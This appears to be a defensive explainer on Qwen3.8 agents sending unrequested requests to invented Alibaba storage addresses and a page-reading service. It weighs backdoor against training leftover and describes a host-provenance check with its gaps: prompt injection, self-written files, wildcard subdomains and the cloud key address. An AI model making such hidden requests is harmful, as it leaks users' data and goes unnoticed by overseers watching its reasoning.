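The difference between versions is a good reason to record the model's version in a profile. A company that moved from Qwen3.7 to Qwen3.8 could have started seeing requests to a foreign storage service without changing its tasks or tools.

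### Leftover or deliberate

Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. The form of the addresses is good evidence that it was left over. InsiderLLM describes paths that contain a date, a trace number and a request number, much like entries in an agent's tool log. According to Vals AI, the dates fall in a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. If the training agents fetched files through a proxy inside Alibaba, and nobody removed its addresses from the records, a model could have learned that downloads go through such addresses.

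The proxy's name also contains "routify", Alibaba's name for its internal system for routing requests to models. InsiderLLM found three Routify addresses in the published code of Qwen's coding agent. However, the file proxy has a different hostname, and nothing public shows that the two systems are connected.

The 512-run study also suggests that the model planned something ordinary and then filled in a memorised address. The model's reasoning did not mention Alibaba or the storage address in any of the 74 runs. In about 30 of them it planned to look for a cached copy of the page, in about 30 for a mirror, and in ten for some kind of proxy. The Alibaba address appeared only when the model wrote the tool call. The researchers then switched off the neurons that they had linked to the behaviour. Doing this during the reasoning hardly changed the rate (17 runs of 128, compared with 14), but doing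 it as the model wrote the address stopped the requests.

In a test on the blog int8, four models each completed 100,000 unfinished download commands. Qwen3.5-9B, an older Qwen model, filled in OpenAI's API about as often as Alibaba's cloud, and presumably nobody at Alibaba had planted OpenAI's address. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model whose developer has no cloud service of its own, filled in Alibaba's cloud one-thirteenth as often as Qwen did. This suggests that models repeat addresses that were common in their training data. But the test didn't include any Qwen3.8 model, so it can't establish what caused the requests in October.

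The main evidence for intent is Cohere's single trace. An intruder might inspect a machine, send a small test file and check that it arrived before stealing data. The lack of an explanation in the model's reasoning also fits intent, since a hidden feature would be of little use if the model announced it. The behavior's rarity doesn't count against intent, because a deliberate feature could depend on a trigger that nobody has found.

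Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Beijing address did not exist, which makes a working channel to Alibaba less likely. A developer who wanted to collect data would normally set up somewhere to receive it. A leftover from training therefore seems more likely, particularly for the file-proxy requests, though only Alibaba has the training records that could confirm it.

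Cohere also has a commercial interest in the story. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) explains that Cohere sells its models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI" and competes with open-weight models such as Qwen. InsiderLLM notes that Cohere's post ends by recommending its own models. But Cohere published the trace and a script for repeating its tests, so others can check its account. The news broke outside Alibaba's business hours, and the company was not immediately available for comment.

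### Which request gave more away

In the 512-run study, the agent made 74 requests to an Alibaba storage address that nobody had mentioned. All of them followed one memorised pattern, and none contained any part of the page the agent was trying to read, although such an address looks alarming in a log.

In the same study, the model also sent 47 requests to r.jina.ai, a public service that fetches web pages for agents. Each request contained the full address of the page the agent was reading. Many agents use the service legitimately, and a reputation check would probably not flag it. But these requests would have revealed more than the requests to Alibaba.

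A page's address can reveal the illness or company a user is researching. Some addresses are effectively passwords, such as a link that opens a shared document for anyone who has it. An agent that passes such a link to a page-reading service gives that service access to the document.

| Request | Destination | What the request would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's upload attempt | A storage address in Beijing that didn't exist | A test string |
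| 74 requests after a refused page | An invented address at Alibaba's file proxy | The user's IP address and the time |
| 47 requests after a refused page | A public page-reading service | The user's IP address, the time and the full address of the page |

Invented addresses can contain data from the agent's work. InsiderLLM describes a bug report from an agent project in which a model requested 11 invented addresses while building an animated scene. One included three values from a data block in the file the agent was working on. The project's developer found no secrets in any of the 11, but a defender still can't assume that requests of this kind are harmless because 74 others were.

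A defender therefore has to judge the owner of a destination separately from the content of a request. The owner affects what the destination might send back and who might keep the data, while the content determines what the agent has disclosed. A combined score based mostly on reputation would have ranked these two destinations in the wrong order.

The owner of an address can be hard to establish. Alibaba runs the storage service, but as with other multi-account services, its customers control the individual storage addresses. Le Recul points out that since the Beijing address didn't exist, someone else could claim it. A defender who attributed the address to Alibaba could later be wrong, even if the domain name hadn't changed.

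Even a request that discloses almost nothing can do harm through the reply. In the bug report, Alibaba's server returned an error page, and the model treated it as frames of the scene it was building. If a stranger took over such an address and returned instructions instead of an error, the reply could act as a prompt injection.

The defender needs the full address of a request to judge its content. Flow records don't include it, and a page address is too short to show up as an unusual upload. Restricting HTTP methods doesn't help either, because an agent normally sends these requests as GETs. The agent's log of tool calls is often the easiest place to find the full address, and a proxy that decrypts traffic can also capture it. A company could then let its agents use r.jina.ai for public pages but refuse any request that contains an internal hostname or a shared-document link.

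Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have had warning of most requests to r.jina.ai, the familiar service, but of none to the invented Alibaba address. The model named r.jina.ai in its reasoning before 42 of the 47 requests to that service, but it never named Alibaba before the other 74 requests.

### How a provenance check works

A provenance check would have blocked the invented address without requiring any judgment about Alibaba, China or the model's intentions. It lets an agent contact a host only if the host has already been named in a source other than the model's own output. Rachid Chabane describes one agent program's version, which accepts hosts named in the user's messages, in tool results, or in a file that states the agent's goal. A company can also accept hosts named in other configuration files, such as the one that lists its package index.

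Suppose the agent from the earlier examples is looking for the manual of its database library.

1. The software around the model starts a list of named hosts. The user's message contains github.com, and the project's configuration contains pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org.
2. The agent runs a search. The results contain docs.example.org and a university site with a copy of the manual, so the software adds both, with a note of where each name came from.
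3. The agent requests docs.example.org. The name is on the list, so the check allows the request. The site returns a 403 error.
4. The model writes a request to an Alibaba storage address. The software compares the host with the list and finds no match. Nothing that the model wrote itself counts as a source, so the check refuses the request and logs it.
5. The model requests the university's copy instead. The search results named that site, so the request goes through.

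The check would also block r.jina.ai here, unless the company had put it in a configuration file. Even then, the company would need a separate rule about which page addresses the agent may send there.

At step 4 the software could ask the user instead of refusing. The program Chabane describes always refuses, because an unattended agent would be stuck waiting for an answer. Asking makes more sense when a developer is working alongside the agent, and the question can be specific: "Nobody has mentioned this host. Should the agent contact it?" The program's developers also considered blocking all outside hosts, but research tasks have to fetch documentation.

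The software has to exclude its own refusal messages from the list. Each refusal contains the name of the blocked host and returns to the model as a tool result. If the software counted the refusal as a source, the agent's next request to the same host would pass.

The check works best at the filtering proxy. If it is only part of the page fetcher, it doesn't cover commands the agent runs in a shell, such as Cohere's upload attempt. An ordinary proxy has no access to the conversation, so the agent's software has to send it the list of named hosts. The software doesn't have to send the prompts themselves, so this is less intrusive than a proxy that reads everything.

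The developer of a tool for blocking the Qwen requests examined 187 requests to invented addresses and found none whose host had appeared earlier in the conversation, so a provenance check would have refused all of them. Other remedies did worse. A standing instruction to the model failed in a comparison test. The researchers who switched off neurons needed three rounds, because each round covered only the forms of the address they had already seen. A list of known-bad addresses would also miss new forms, whereas a provenance check doesn't depend on recognising the address.

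### The one measured cost

A rule that refuses unfamiliar hosts will also refuse some useful ones. Only one measurement of this problem seems to exist, and it comes from an AI agent that publishes notes on its own work. In November 2026, the agent applied the rule to its log of 4,430 fetches from 1,333 hosts since late July. The rule would have refused 225 fetches, or 5%. If the operator's instructions also counted as a source of addresses, it would have refused 205.

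The refused fetches went mostly to documentation sites, package indexes, a web archive, and page-reading services that the agent used on purpose, and none resembled the Qwen addresses. A model learns many such addresses in training, so it can request the documentation for a popular programming language without looking up the address. A company could reduce these refusals fairly easily by listing the common documentation sites once in a configuration file.

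The 225 refusals over about 15 weeks average roughly two a day. One developer could answer that many questions with reasonable care. A company with 100 similar agents would get about 200 a day, and its staff would soon develop the same approval fatigue that other permission prompts cause.

This is one agent's account of its own behaviour, and nobody else appears to have checked it. The agent runs on a GLM model, not a Qwen one. It starts each session by reading files and feeds full of web addresses. These count as tool results, so its requests were unusually likely to pass. An agent that starts with a short question and relies on the model's memory would probably have more requests refused. The count left out traffic to package registries and code hosts, whose names come from configuration files.

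A refusal alone does not mean that a request is likely to be harmful. If the check refuses every harmful request of this kind and 5% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20. A new destination had the same ratio in the earlier example, and that sign alone left the odds of harm at 1 to 500. The check is therefore useful for stopping a request until the address has a source, but a company that investigated every refusal would waste most of its effort.

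### Hosts that pass but shouldn't

The check establishes that a name came from outside the model, but not that the source was trustworthy. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page and the page includes the name of the attacker's server, that name will appear in a tool result when the agent reads the page, and the check will allow a request to the server. The check therefore gives little protection against prompt injection, though it works well against addresses that the model makes up.

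The proxy check may help more with compromised packages, whose malicious code often contacts a server that the conversation has never mentioned. The check would refuse that connection, but it would also block legitimate installation scripts that download from other sites. The agent's measurement of its own log didn't include connections of this kind, so it is unknown how often the check would block legitimate installations.

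Files make the source of an address harder to trace. Suppose an agent writes an invented address in its notes on Monday and reads the notes on Tuesday. The address now arrives as a tool result, although it came from the model. The agent that measured its own refusals had this problem, since it had written some of the files that supplied its addresses. A stricter check would ignore files the agent had written, and the labels that Bao and colleagues attach to such files could help identify them. But the stricter check would refuse more than 5% of requests, and an agent that keeps long-term notes would lose some addresses it had properly found the day before.

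Matching rules can also let too much through. The program that Chabane describes accepts any subdomain of a named host. This helps when a user mentions example.org and the manual is at docs.example.org. But a single mention of a cloud storage domain would act like a wildcard on an allow-list, so the agent could contact any storage address there, including one the model had invented. A company should accept subdomains only where one organisation controls the whole domain.

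The same program lets requests to the user's own machine and local network pass without a source for the address. A coding agent needs this to test its work. But on a cloud server, the defender should make sure the exemption doesn't include the address that supplies access keys. In int8's test of four models, 226 completions contained that address, and four of those completions included a request for the keys themselves.

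The check compares only hosts, so it can't detect an invented name within a permitted service. InsiderLLM cites a study of 16 code-writing models in which, on average, at least 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models did not exist. If an agent requests an invented package from pypi.org, the host passes the check, and the request may fail. But a stranger could have claimed the name, as with the storage address in Beijing. A company could extend the check to package names or use a mirror of approved packages.

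Finally, the check can stop working without anyone noticing. An early tool for blocking the Qwen addresses had its enforcement off for a time, with no warning, and a request got out. The two-request test described earlier also works here with a small change. The tester has the agent's software request a host from the user's message, which should succeed, and a working host that nobody has named, which should fail. The second host's name must come from the test program, because the check will correctly allow the request if the name appears in the conversation.
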